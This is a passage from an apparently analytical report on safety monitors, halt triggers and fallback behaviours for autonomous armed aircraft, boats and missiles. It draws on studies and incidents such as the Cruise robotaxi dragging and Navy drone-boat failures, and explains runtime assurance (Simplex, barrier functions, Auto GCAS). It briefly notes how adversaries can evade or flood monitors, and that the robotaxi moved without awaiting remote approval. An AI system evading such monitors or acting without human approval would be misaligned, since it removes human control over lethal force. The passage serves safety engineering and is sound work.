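Each method misses different events, so a designer might use several together. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues tried this in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (April 2026), on software that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways absent from its training data. By their strict standard, the software was wrong on 20.2 percent of the images.

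They added three monitors. A limit check rejected images from positions or angles outside a normal landing approach. An input check rejected images with unusual brightness, color saturation, complexity or number of edges. A model check rejected detections whose internal values fell outside the range of correct detections in training. All figures below are percentages of the full set of images.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected |
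| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Limit check | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 |
| Input check | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 |
| Model check | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 |

Together the monitors caught about half of the errors, only slightly more than chance would have. They rejected 40.8 percent of all images. Rejecting that many at random would have caught about 8.2 percentage points of error, compared with the monitors' 9.7. The model check was the exception, catching roughly twice as many errors as random rejection would have. This comparison is a less suitable test of the limit check, which is meant to enforce the approved conditions whether or not the software works outside them.

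The input check did much better when Dario and colleagues deliberately spoiled the images. Under the heaviest random noise, the software failed on 82 percent of images and the check rejected every one. But under medium frosted blur, the software failed on 39 of every 100 images, and the check caught only 6 of those failures. A weapon could reasonably use such a check to detect a badly degraded camera, but not to detect most wrong labels. Dario and colleagues say that the monitors reject too many good results for use in safety-critical systems.

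### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a hand-picked threshold with a ranking. Developers score, say, 999 ordinary images that the software did not train on. If 19 of them score at least as high as a new image, the new image has a p-value of (19 + 1) / (999 + 1), or 2 percent. An aircraft that halts whenever the p-value is 5 percent or less will halt, on average, for at most 5 percent of ordinary images. This limit holds for any score and any classifier, however bad.

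The proof assumes exchangeability, meaning that the new image and the 999 others would be equally likely to arrive in any order. The guarantee also covers only false alarms. If a score does not distinguish excavators from tanks, its p-values will still be valid but will be useless for telling the two apart.

The same ranking can produce a set of labels that contains the correct one 95 percent of the time. An aircraft could then attack only when the set contains "tank" and nothing else. But the 95 percent is an average, so the set could contain the correct label 99 percent of the time in open desert and far less often in villages. The set also can't contain the vehicle's true type if that type is not on the list.

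Exchangeability is hard to satisfy with a moving weapon, because successive images of one vehicle resemble one another and the mix of images changes when an aircraft flies from desert to town. A requirement that cites a conformal guarantee should therefore specify the terrain and season of the reference images and require evidence that the false-alarm rate holds in flight under those conditions.

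### Adding up weak evidence

Some faults are too faint to show in any one image. A lens that slowly fogs over makes every image slightly odd and none of them alarming. Sequential tests add up this evidence. The best known is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which *Graph-Spectral Fusion of Wavelet Packets and Higher-Order Statistics for Anomaly Detection* (2026) applies to industrial networks because a gradual attack may escape a test of single frames. It keeps a running total g:

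gₜ = max(0, gₜ₋₁ + sₜ − ν)

Here sₜ is the anomaly score of the latest observation and ν is a reference value. The weapon halts when g reaches a threshold h. Suppose ordinary scores average 1, ν is 1.5 and h is 4. Ordinary observations lower g by 0.5 on average until it reaches zero. If the fogged lens then raises every score to 2, each observation adds 0.5 to g and the aircraft halts after eight observations, whereas a detector that required a single score of 3 would never halt it.

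As *Sequential analysis in a continuous spin-noise quantum sensor* (2025) recounts, Lorden showed that CUSUM has the shortest worst-case average delay of any test with the same average time to a false alarm. The result assumes that observations are independent and that CUSUM's total is calculated from the known distributions of scores before and after the change. According to *Autonomous Hamiltonian certification and changepoint detection* (2026), the time to a false alarm can be exponentially longer than the detection delay, so a slightly longer wait can prevent many needless halts.

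A detector that averages 100 hours before a false alarm can still raise one in the first hour. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) contrasts controlling this average with limiting the probability of a false alarm, which often slows detection.

Conformal test martingales offer the stricter kind. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025) explains them using a gambler who bets that something has changed. The gambler starts with 1 unit of capital and bets at fair odds on each new p-value. For example, the capital might grow by half when the p-value is below 50 percent and shrink by half otherwise. Twelve low p-values in a row would then turn 1 unit into about 130. If the weapon halts when the capital passes 100, the probability that it ever halts on ordinary, exchangeable data is at most 1 percent. But a long normal period drains the capital, so a fault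 that starts late takes longer to detect.

These tests also need a reference set. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) notes that if the test adds each new image to the set, images from after the change soon make later ones look normal. A fixed set avoids this but invalidates the classical proof. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) describes a repair that subtracts a penalty for the fixed set's limited accuracy. Other designs have no proof. For example, *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) uses a fixed set and reports only the false-alarm rates measured over the periods tested.

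A test on ships shows the benefit of accumulating evidence and how a guarantee can fail. Abdul Razak, Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential RF Fingerprinting for AIS*, recorded the identification signals of ships in the Bosphorus over 13 days in September 2026. Small hardware differences give each transmitter a recognizable signature. The task was to detect transmitters missing from a list of known ships compiled at least ten days earlier. At a 5 percent false alarm rate, a test of single signals caught 66 percent of the unknown transmitters, while CUSUM, which accumulates evidence across signals, caught 85 percent. CUSUM typically took 17 signals to raise the alarm, compared with 11 for the simpler test.

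At one threshold, the theoretical formula gave an average of at least 21,000 signals before a false alarm, but the researchers measured about 108. The known ships' signatures had drifted since the first recordings, so the formula's assumption no longer held.

In the hypothetical case, each aircraft makes about 100 observations an hour, so 17 observations would take about ten minutes. That is fast enough to catch a fogged lens, but detecting an ambulance beside a single target would require a detector that works on one image.

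### The base-rate problem

Suppose the ten aircraft carry a detector that catches 95 percent of anomalies and raises a false alarm on 5 percent of ordinary observations. This is far better than the scores in the tests on aerial photographs. In the invented hour, with 10 anomalies among 1,000 observations, it would produce:

- 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 genuine halts
- 990 × 0.05 = 49.5 false alarms
- 59 halts in all, of which 9.5 / 59, or 16 percent, are genuine

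The detector would also miss one anomaly every two hours. A commander who hears that it is "95 percent accurate" might expect 95 percent of the halts to be genuine. The actual share is much lower because ordinary observations outnumber anomalies by 99 to 1, so false alarms from 5 percent of the ordinary observations outnumber the 95 percent of anomalies that are detected. The halts would come about once a minute, a heavy load for one operator.

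Catching more anomalies would barely raise the share of halts that are genuine, which would be only 17 percent even if the detector caught all ten. If the hour had one anomaly instead of ten, only 2 percent of the halts would be genuine. To make half of the halts genuine with ten anomalies, developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate to just under 1 percent.

At the error rates Almansour and Tonguz measured, the arrangement would not work. If developers held the miss rate at 5 percent, an 83 percent false-alarm rate would cause more than 800 needless halts an hour. If they instead held the false-alarm rate at 5 percent, an 83 percent miss rate would leave more than eight of the ten anomalies undetected.

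Hodge and colleagues recommend requiring a specific false-alarm rate at a given detection rate, instead of asking for a "robust" detector. A drafter should also state how many observations the weapon makes in an hour and how many of them are likely to be anomalous, because how often the weapon halts depends on those numbers too.

### Setting the threshold

With a higher threshold, the detector raises fewer false alarms but misses more anomalies. The table shows this trade-off for the hypothetical detector, assuming that ordinary and anomalous scores each follow a bell curve of the same width.

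| False-alarm rate | False alarms per hour | Anomalies caught | Anomalies missed | Share of halts that are genuine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 99 | 9.8 | 0.2 | 9% |
| 5% | 49.5 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 16% |
| 1% | 9.9 | 8.3 | 1.7 | 46% |
| 0.1% | 1.0 | 5.8 | 4.2 | 85% |

In the ship data, too, the detection rate fell from 85 to 74 to 64 percent as Abdul Razak and colleagues lowered the false-alarm rate from 5 to 2 to 1 percent.

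Choosing a row requires judging how much worse a missed anomaly is than a needless halt. Moving from the 5 percent setting to the 1 percent setting avoids about 40 false alarms an hour but misses about 1.2 more anomalies, so it is worthwhile only if one missed anomaly is less harmful than about 34 needless halts. More generally, if a miss is R times as bad as a needless halt, the weapon should halt whenever the probability of an anomaly exceeds 1 / (1 + R). The 5 percent setting is optimal when R is 99, which means halting when that probability exceeds 1 percent.

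Nobody can calculate R from first principles. Many missed anomalies would still end in a lawful attack, but in a few cases the weapon might kill the people in an ambulance. A needless halt does far less harm to the mission of a loitering aircraft than to that of a ship's gun, and even less when a backup controller can take over. Each halt also does more harm when there are many, because the same operator has to handle them all. Commanders and lawyers should therefore choose R separately for each trigger, and developers should turn it into a threshold. A detector for ambulances should have a much lower threshold than one for unfamiliar paint.

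The threshold also needs to be checked against recent local data. When Abdul Razak and colleagues reused their original threshold after ten days, false alarms rose from the intended 5 percent to 21 percent. In the invented case, that would mean about 207 false alarms an hour instead of 50. They then reset the threshold using a few hours of new signals from known ships, which lowered the rate to 5.3 percent while catching 89 percent of unknown transmitters. A military could similarly reset its threshold using images from a surveillance flight over the target area, if analysts first confirmed that the images showed nothing unusual.

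An opponent can try to hide anomalies, for instance with the small, deliberate image changes that *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) lists among the threats to radar recognition. They can also provoke false alarms, by jamming sensors or parking strange-looking vehicles in view, until the weapon is useless or its users raise the alarm threshold.

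## Choosing what the weapon does while it waits

At the 5 percent false-alarm rate used above, the ten aircraft in the invented case would halt 59 times in the hour, and about five in six of those halts would be false alarms. An aircraft's behavior while it waits for an answer therefore has to be safe if something is wrong, without disrupting the mission much if the alarm is false. An order to "stop" is too vague, because a weapon can stop shooting and keep moving, and most aircraft have to keep moving.

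### A ladder of fallbacks

Designers have at least seven fallback behaviors to choose from. The table runs roughly from the easiest to undo to the hardest.

| Fallback | Safe only if | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep tracking but withhold fire | The sensors work, and the fault cannot override the block on firing | The target may escape or shoot back |
| Restrict targets or area | The fault affects only the targets or ground now off limits | Attacks continue, so a misjudged fault can still kill |
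| Hold position or loiter | There is room, fuel, and no traffic or enemy fire nearby | Time, and exposure to attack |
| Hand over to manual control | The link is fast and an operator is free | One person's full attention |
| Return | Navigation works and the route home is clear | That weapon's part in the mission |
| Abort to a safe impact point | The weapon can still reach ground known to be empty | The weapon |
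| Self-neutralize | Disarming is reliable and nobody is underneath | The weapon, plus debris or an unexploded warhead |

Because most halts will be false alarms, the first response should be one that the operator can undo. If the aircraft destroyed themselves at every halt, most of the aircraft lost would be healthy.

The best first step is usually for the weapon to hold fire while it keeps tracking, which also gives the operator fresh images to judge. This requires a way to block firing that still works when the targeting software has failed. An electrical switch between the targeting computer and the weapon release, controlled by a separate monitor, would do this better than adding code to the targeting software.

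Restricting targets is the only option in the table that lets the weapon keep attacking without an operator's answer. After an alarm about an unfamiliar vehicle, an aircraft could leave that vehicle alone and look for others. This would keep the group working despite about 50 false alarms an hour. But the aircraft would use the same camera and software to assess the next vehicle, and the alarm doesn't show whether the vehicle is strange or the lens has fogged, so the sample triggers halt the whole aircraft. An operator who has seen the image can then tell the aircraft to skip that vehicle and carry on.

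None of these behaviors is safe in all conditions. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Barak Or, 2026) reviews research on systems that approve or block a robot's actions while it operates. It concludes that a safe stop, a call to a human and a backup controller "each require their own validity conditions." The review presents this as a limitation of such systems and does not test it, but recent accidents with drone boats and a robotaxi support it.

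Even a plain stop needs room. In the review's example, a warehouse robot moves at 1.2 m/s, takes 0.25 seconds to react and brakes at 1.6 m/s². It travels 0.30 m before braking and 0.45 m while braking, and its designers add a margin of 0.20 m, so it needs 0.95 m in total. If the robot can confirm only 0.80 m of clear floor, it would stop with 0.05 m to spare instead of the intended 0.20 m.

An aircraft needs far more room. At speed v and bank angle θ, it turns in a circle of radius v² / (g tan θ), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 30 m/s and a 30-degree bank, the radius is about 160 m. One of the sample triggers halts an aircraft 200 m from the edge of the box. At 30 m/s, an aircraft heading straight for the edge could turn away with about 40 m to spare, but at 40 m/s it would need about 280 m and would cross the edge. The engineers who choose the fallback therefore have to check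 that the commander's margins leave enough room for it.

### Boats that idled

In May 2025 the US Navy tried to launch 30 drone boats that ran on Lattice, autonomy software from Anduril. According to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, the boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* reports that more than a dozen idled. The idled boats became a potential hazard to other vessels in the exercise, and military personnel towed them to shore through the night, finishing at 9 a.m.

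The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely, but four sailors warned in a follow-up report of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless the software's configuration was immediately corrected and vetted. According to Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, Anduril replied that a software fault had forced the towing of several vessels and was fixed before testing resumed.

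Idling is a sensible default for a boat that cannot use its commands, and much better than speeding off in a random direction. But it endangered the people around the boats instead of the boats themselves. In wartime, a row of motionless boats would also be easy to hit or capture.

A collision two months later shows how a motionless boat can endanger others. During a Navy test off California, one drone boat stalled, and while officials tried to fix a software glitch, another hit its side, vaulted over its deck and crashed back into the water. A person with direct knowledge blamed software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and the external autonomy software, according to Reuters, which obtained videos of the collision.

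This stall was a malfunction and probably not a planned fallback, but a boat that halted on purpose would have been in the same situation. A halted vehicle is safe only if others nearby know about it and can avoid it. For the ten aircraft, the simplest precaution is to assign each one its own circling altitude before launch, so that they stay apart even if they cannot communicate, which matters most when all ten halt together.

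### The Cruise robotaxi

Moving to a supposedly safer place can be worse than staying put. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the next nine seconds from investigation reports that Cruise commissioned. The taxi hit the pedestrian at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. About 0.05 seconds later, it started moving again to pull over and dragged her 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

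The pull-over was a fallback meant to bring the taxi to a "minimal risk condition," the automated driving industry's term for a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman notes that, despite the name, the definition does not require the risk to be minimal.

Cruise's software chose between pulling over and staying still according to the type of collision. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software mistook this collision for a side impact, so the taxi pulled over. The software chose its fallback using the same faulty picture of the scene that had made a fallback necessary. A weapon could make the same mistake, for example if an aircraft halts its mission because its satellite position looks wrong, then uses that position to fly home. Designers should generally base the choice of fallback only on information that the trigger has not put in doubt.

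The taxi also did not wait for remote staff. They connected to it within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear what had happened, but by then it was already moving. Koopman argues that the taxi should at least have needed their approval to move, and *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) likewise says that one would have expected it to ask for guidance. Koopman suspects that criticism of earlier robotaxis for stopping and blocking traffic encouraged Cruise to get its cars out of the way quickly. Military users could face similar pressure to shorten the wait if a few false alarms let targets escape.

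A much cruder check ended the dragging. The pedestrian's body resisted the taxi's motion, a front wheel spun, and the software responded to the wheel slip by stopping the car. It never recognized that someone was underneath. Without this check, the taxi might have gone on for up to 100 feet. Cruise later recalled the software on 950 vehicles and changed it so that a taxi in the same situation would stay where it was.

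The case is weaker evidence for aircraft than for ground robots and boats, because a car can stay still. But its lesson about choosing a fallback based on bad information applies to any machine with more than one fallback.

### Ships, aircraft and missiles

A drone boat in open water can idle for hours if other vessels keep clear, but the guns that defend a crewed ship cannot safely pause during a missile attack. A better fallback for those guns may be to hold fire in the sector where a friendly aircraft has appeared and keep firing elsewhere, or to return control to the crew.

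An aircraft can wait only as long as its fuel allows. If it has 50 minutes of fuel, needs 20 to get home and must land with 10 in reserve, it can circle for 20 minutes. Circling also makes it predictable, which is a serious drawback near air defenses. The safest holding area may be several kilometers away, where the aircraft can no longer see the target.

A missile has the fewest options. CNAS (2021) describes "fire-and-forget" munitions, which complete an attack on their own after a person fires them. Such a missile usually can't request approval or wait for it, so it can only turn aside or disarm itself.

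Turning aside works only if the missile begins early enough. Suppose it can accelerate sideways at 50 m/s², about five times the acceleration due to gravity. If it turns aside t seconds before impact, its impact point moves by roughly ½ × 50 × t² meters. That is 625 m with five seconds left, 100 m with two and only 25 m with one. At 25 m, the warhead's fragments may still reach the target. Or's review makes the general point that a correct decision to block an action is useless if it comes after the machine is physically committed.

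Someone also has to choose the safe impact point before launch, and the ground there has to stay empty. If the missile can no longer reach a safe point, the only option left is to disarm the warhead. The missile would still hit something at high speed, but without an explosion.

### When the link is down

If the communications link is lost, the operator cannot control the aircraft manually or answer it immediately, so the aircraft has to rely on behaviors it can carry out alone. A set of review questions for unmanned aircraft, hosted by the consultancy Dayton Aerospace, says designers need to settle how the aircraft and the operator each recognize that the link is lost, and what the aircraft does if the link never returns.

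The weapon and the operator's station should detect a lost link at about the same time. In the invented case, an aircraft halts after 60 seconds without contact. If the operator's screen reports the loss after 10 seconds, the operator may assume that the aircraft has already stopped attacking, when it could continue for another 50 seconds. The screen should therefore show both that the link has failed and when the aircraft is due to halt.

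Returning home is a common response to a lost link, but it has its own risks. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) covers the hazards of unmanned systems. Slides on the Pentagon's safety guidance from NDIA, a US defense industry association, list "unsafe UxS [unmanned system] returns to base" as a separate hazard from lost communications and the inadvertent firing of weapons. An aircraft might fly home through airspace that friendly air defenses are guarding, or reach a crowded airfield with a missile still armed. An enemy who jams the link may also jam satellite navigation, so a plan to return home can fail in the situation it was designed for. Motion sensors can guide the aircraft instead, but their error grows with time, which is a reason to leave early.

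*Navigating the Minefield* (Bell 2025), a paper for the US Army War College, suggests that weapons should generally not attack after a complete loss of communications. It allows an exception for limited actions that commanders have vetted in advance, within strict bounds of area and time, by weapons that can return to base or deactivate themselves. The exception makes sense when the lost link is the only problem, since the commander may have expected jamming and planned for it. It should not cover an aircraft that has also detected an ambulance beside its target. Otherwise, an enemy could remove the requirement for human approval by jamming the request.

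### If nobody answers

Even if a missing answer counts as a no, designers still need to specify a sequence of actions that ends somewhere safe, because an aircraft cannot stay halted forever. For instance, the aircraft could withhold fire and track the target, then move to its holding area, then fly home when its fuel runs low or its authorization is about to expire.

The request should also go to someone else before the time runs out. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) covers AI in business and public services, but its rule for expanding a system's autonomy applies well to weapons. The rule allows more autonomy only when each part of the system's safety has a measurable signal, a response fixed in advance and a clearly assigned person to take over the problem. In the invented case, a named deputy should receive any request that the operator has not opened.

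The system also needs a rule for late answers. If an operator approves an attack based on an image that is three minutes old, a vehicle moving at 30 km/h has travelled 1.5 km since the image was taken, and civilians may have arrived. Each approval should name the aircraft and the target and expire after a set time. The aircraft should treat an approval that arrives later as no answer and send a new request. How long approvals should last depends on how fast the scene changes and how quickly people can decide.

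### Giving control back

A machine can be especially dangerous when it changes mode. In June 2025, support vessels were towing drone boats out of a California harbor for a Navy test, with the drones' engines in neutral and their autonomy switched off, according to Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, excerpted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026). An operator on the dock accidentally sent a message that disabled one drone's safety lock and turned on its autonomy mode. In that mode the drone had to keep 80 meters away from all other objects, but it was tied to its towboat. It sped off, swerved from side to side and capsized the towboat, throwing the captain, who had no way to take control of the drone, into the water. Another crew pulled him out, and he was not seriously hurt.

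Keeping 80 meters clear is a good rule at sea, but a boat on a tow rope can't follow it. Engineers addressed the change of mode rather than the rule, adding a physical button that blocks accidental commands and making the boats display their current mode prominently. Both changes would also help with weapons that resume after a halt, and might have prevented the Patriot crew's mistake in 2003.

A safer handover for one of the ten aircraft might go as follows:

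1. The operator's screen shows the aircraft's mode, why it halted and what it will do next if nobody acts.
2. The operator takes control with a deliberate action, and the aircraft confirms it. Until then, the aircraft continues its fallback.
3. The weapon stays locked during the change. Unlocking it takes a separate action.
4. Manual control starts from whatever the aircraft is doing. If it is in a 30-degree turn, it stays in the turn until the operator moves the controls, instead of snapping level. Engineers call this bumpless transfer.
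5. When the operator returns the aircraft to autonomous mode, it searches first. It attacks only after it has found the approved target again and confirmed that no trigger applies.

The steps take time, and one operator cannot fly ten aircraft by hand. Manual control is therefore useful for a single difficult case, such as guiding a damaged aircraft home, but a poor plan for handling 59 halts in an hour.

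### Standards for failing safely

A general standard for this kind of design, IEEE 7009, has existed since July 2024. IEEE (2024), the engineering association, describes it as a baseline of methods and tools for building fail-safe mechanisms into autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. Wallace, who chaired the group that wrote it, calls it a "requirement-based framework" in *IEEE Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems* and notes that anyone can get it for free.

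*Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, an abstract on the European standards website StandICT.eu, goes further and describes planned tests that would grade how safely a system fails, on a scale from "weak to strong." The scale does not appear in IEEE's summary of the published standard, so a drafter should check the standard itself before requiring a particular score.

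A general standard for autonomous systems can specify how a manufacturer should design and document a fallback, but not whether a particular armed aircraft over a particular town should circle or return to base. Whoever writes a weapon's specification still has to choose a fallback for each trigger, and should do so early because some fallbacks need hardware, such as a separate firing lock. The Department of Defense's earlier *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition* similarly told program managers to address its safety rules at design reviews.

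### Fallbacks for the invented case

The table below assigns a fallback to each sample trigger. The fallbacks are for reusable aircraft that each have their own circling altitude and a preset route home, and that can steer their missiles away after launch. "Lock" means blocking the weapon release with a switch that the targeting software does not control.

If no answer comes after any halt, the aircraft flies home with its weapons locked when the hour ends or its fuel runs low, whichever happens first. It may self-destruct only as a last resort, when it cannot get home and is over ground that the commander marked as empty before launch.

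| Trigger | Fallback at once | Safe only if | Otherwise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A strike would land after the hour ends | All ten lock and fly home | They can land one at a time | Wait near the landing site at separate altitudes |
| The aircraft or its target is within 200 m of the edge of the box | Lock, turn inward and circle | The aircraft can turn in that space | Set a wider margin before launch |
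| An aircraft has made two strikes | Lock and keep observing | It has fuel to spare | Fly home |
| The target's label changes, or the novelty score is too high | Lock and track the vehicle from a distance | The camera works | Circle without tracking |
| Satellite and motion-sensor positions disagree | Lock, climb and circle using motion sensors | The wait is short, so drift stays small | Fly home early |
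| No contact for 60 seconds | Lock and circle at the assigned altitude | Navigation still works | Fly home using motion sensors |
| The group has made three strikes in five minutes | All ten lock and circle at separate altitudes | No air defenses are in range | Move to a holding area farther away |
| An ambulance or an apparently unarmed person is near the target | Lock, track from a distance and steer away any missile in flight | The missile can reach empty ground | Disarm the missile |
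| New rules of engagement arrive | All ten lock and circle | Every aircraft receives the message | The 60-second contact trigger halts any aircraft that has lost its link |
| The operator or an observer sees something unexpected | The chosen aircraft lock and circle | The link works | The 60-second contact trigger halts them |

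## Using a verified backup controller instead of a human halt

The fallbacks above, such as circling or flying home, are only as reliable as the software that starts them and carries them out. Runtime assurance is a way of designing that software so that engineers can prove it will keep a vehicle within stated limits, even if the main software fails. It also acts in milliseconds, whereas a person needs seconds or minutes. For some of the sample triggers, it is therefore reasonable to replace the human halt with a verified backup controller that takes over, corrects the problem and lets the mission continue. This is not reasonable for triggers that concern the target.

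### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed Simplex, the best-known form of runtime assurance, in the 1990s. Sha explains the idea in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (2008) using the example of sorting a list. Suppose a programmer has a slow sorting program that is proven correct and a fast one that is too complicated to verify. The system runs the fast program first, but allows it only to rearrange items, never to add, change or delete them. The system then makes a quick pass down the list to check that it is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the output is always correct and usually fast.

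A flight computer often can't check a steering command in this way, because it has no information showing whether the command is right. Sha proposes checking instead whether the aircraft could still recover after carrying out the command. The system rejects the command if the aircraft might not recover, and otherwise accepts it, even if it is the wrong command.

Simplex has four parts:

1. The primary controller proposes a command. It is complex and unverified, and may be a neural network or a human pilot.
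2. The backup controller is simple and verified. It computes its own command at every step, so that one is always ready.
3. The monitor predicts where the proposed command would take the aircraft and compares the result with the limits.
4. The switch sends the primary's command to the controls if the monitor accepts it, and the backup's command if not.

The proof covers the last three parts and assumes nothing about the first, the primary controller. Engineers can therefore change that controller without repeating the proof, as Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*. This is a considerable advantage for a weapon whose developers keep retraining its software.

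Sha's example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is complex and was new with the aircraft, while its secondary controller is based on the control laws of the 747, which had been in use for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

Sha lists three properties that engineers must verify. Faults in the complex software must not be able to corrupt the simple part, the simple part must run on time, and it must keep working despite every fault the designers assumed could occur. The first matters most for a weapon, because its halt must still work after a fault in the targeting software.

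### Recoverable states and the switching rule

An aircraft's state is its position, speed, heading and anything else that affects where it can go next. The constraint set contains every state that breaks no limit at this moment. An aircraft can be in this set and still be unable to avoid leaving it. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything yet, but it cannot brake in time to avoid the wall.

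The monitor therefore uses a smaller set, containing only the states from which the backup controller can keep the aircraft within its limits from then on. Hobbs and colleagues call this the safe set. Other engineers call it the recoverable set, which describes it better. In symbols, if φ(x) measures how far state x is from breaking a limit:

- Constraint set: C = {x : φ(x) ≥ 0}
- Recoverable set: R = {x : the path from x under the backup controller never leaves C}

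Let F(x, u) be the state that follows if the aircraft carries out command u in state x. The switching rule is then:

send u if F(x, u) is in R; otherwise send the backup's command

The aircraft starts in R. Any command that the monitor accepts keeps it in R, and so does every backup command, by the definition of R. The aircraft therefore never leaves R, whatever the primary controller proposes.

There are two ways to test whether a state is in R. Engineers can work out the set in advance as a formula, which is quick to check in flight but hard to find for a complicated aircraft. Or the monitor can simulate the backup maneuver many times a second and check that it ends somewhere safe, such as a holding circle. Simulation adapts better to changing conditions, but its errors grow the further ahead it runs. A holding circle is safe only while the fuel lasts, so fuel has to be one of the limits.

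### A turn at the edge of the box

Suppose an aircraft is flying at 50 m/s straight at the edge of its permitted area. Its backup maneuver is a turn at 45 degrees of bank. The radius of the turn is

v² / (g tan θ) = 50² / (9.81 × 1) ≈ 255 m

The aircraft gets 255 m closer to the edge before flying parallel to it. If the computer and the roll into the turn take one second, the aircraft first covers another 50 m, so the monitor must act at least 305 m from the edge.

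The distance needed also depends on the aircraft's heading and which way it turns. If it is approaching the edge at a shallow angle of 30 degrees, turning away takes 255 × (1 − cos 30°), or 34 m. With 25 m added for the delay, the monitor can switch to the backup as late as 59 m from the edge. But if the backup can turn only toward the edge, the aircraft needs about 500 m. The recoverable set therefore depends as much on the backup controller as on the aircraft, and adding a second maneuver can greatly enlarge it.

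With a 10 m/s tailwind, the aircraft flying straight at the edge drifts outward throughout the turn and needs about 400 m. A monitor that checks ten times a second should add several more meters, because the aircraft moves between checks.

The computer is better than a human operator for a limit like this one, because an operator who took ten seconds to read a message and respond would need 500 m for the delay alone.

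### Correcting a command instead of replacing it

Simplex either accepts a command or replaces it entirely. A control barrier function allows smaller corrections. It is a number h that is positive inside the recoverable set and zero at its edge, and the controller has to obey

dh/dt + αh ≥ 0

where α is a positive constant that the designer chooses. Far from the edge, h may fall quickly. As h approaches zero, the rate at which it may fall also approaches zero, so the vehicle never crosses the edge. Among all the commands that satisfy this condition, the filter sends the one closest to what the primary controller asked for.

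Take a drone boat moving at 10 m/s toward a boundary d meters away, with brakes that can slow it by at most 1 m/s². It needs v²/2, or 50 m, to stop. A suitable barrier function is h = 2d − v², which is zero when the boat has just enough room. At 10 m/s, with α set to 0.5 per second, the condition becomes

acceleration ≤ (d − 50)/20 − 1

Suppose the boat's software keeps commanding an acceleration of 0.5 m/s². The table shows what the boat would do at each distance if it were still moving at 10 m/s.

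| Distance to the boundary | Barrier function | Simplex |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80 m | Speeds up at 0.5 m/s² | Speeds up at 0.5 m/s² |
| 70 m | Holds its speed | Speeds up at 0.5 m/s² |
| 60 m | Slows at 0.5 m/s² | Speeds up at 0.5 m/s² |
| 50 m | Slows at 1 m/s² | Slows at 1 m/s² |

The barrier function intervenes earlier and more gently. Hobbs and colleagues consider this its main advantage, because a Simplex switch can "chatter," flipping back and forth between two controllers and wearing out the machinery. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) instead lists chattering as a problem of barrier functions, along with the computing they need to find the best command in flight. It recommends Simplex for systems with little time and computing power. Both designs can probably chatter if engineers build them badly.

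The choice matters less for a weapon than for a robot arm. A command to release a missile can't be scaled down the way a steering command can, so the monitor can only pass it or block it.

### The F-16's automatic recovery

The best evidence that such a system works in service comes from a crewed fighter. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, flying nearby, radioed three orders to recover. At about the time of the third, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

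Auto GCAS is a form of Simplex in which the human pilot is the unverified controller. It continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery maneuver began now, and starts the maneuver if that path touches a buffer around the terrain on its onboard map. The F-16 version has a single maneuver, a roll to wings level and a 5 g pull, which pilots already know from training.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. The company's head in Israel gave the same figures as minimums, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026), which reported in December that Israel will fit the system to its own F-16s. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives a slightly lower count, 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. It also states that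 flying a working aircraft into the ground accounts for 75 percent of F-16 fatalities, and that the system can prevent 98 percent of these. The 98 percent figure describes what the system can do, and the count of saves doesn't show how often it fails, because it leaves out any crashes the system did not prevent. The US Navy evidently finds the record convincing, since it will start fitting the system to two more types of aircraft, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* (2026).

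The designers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. They worried that needless activations would turn pilots against the system. One pilot told researchers that a single false "fly-up" would probably lead pilots to switch it off.

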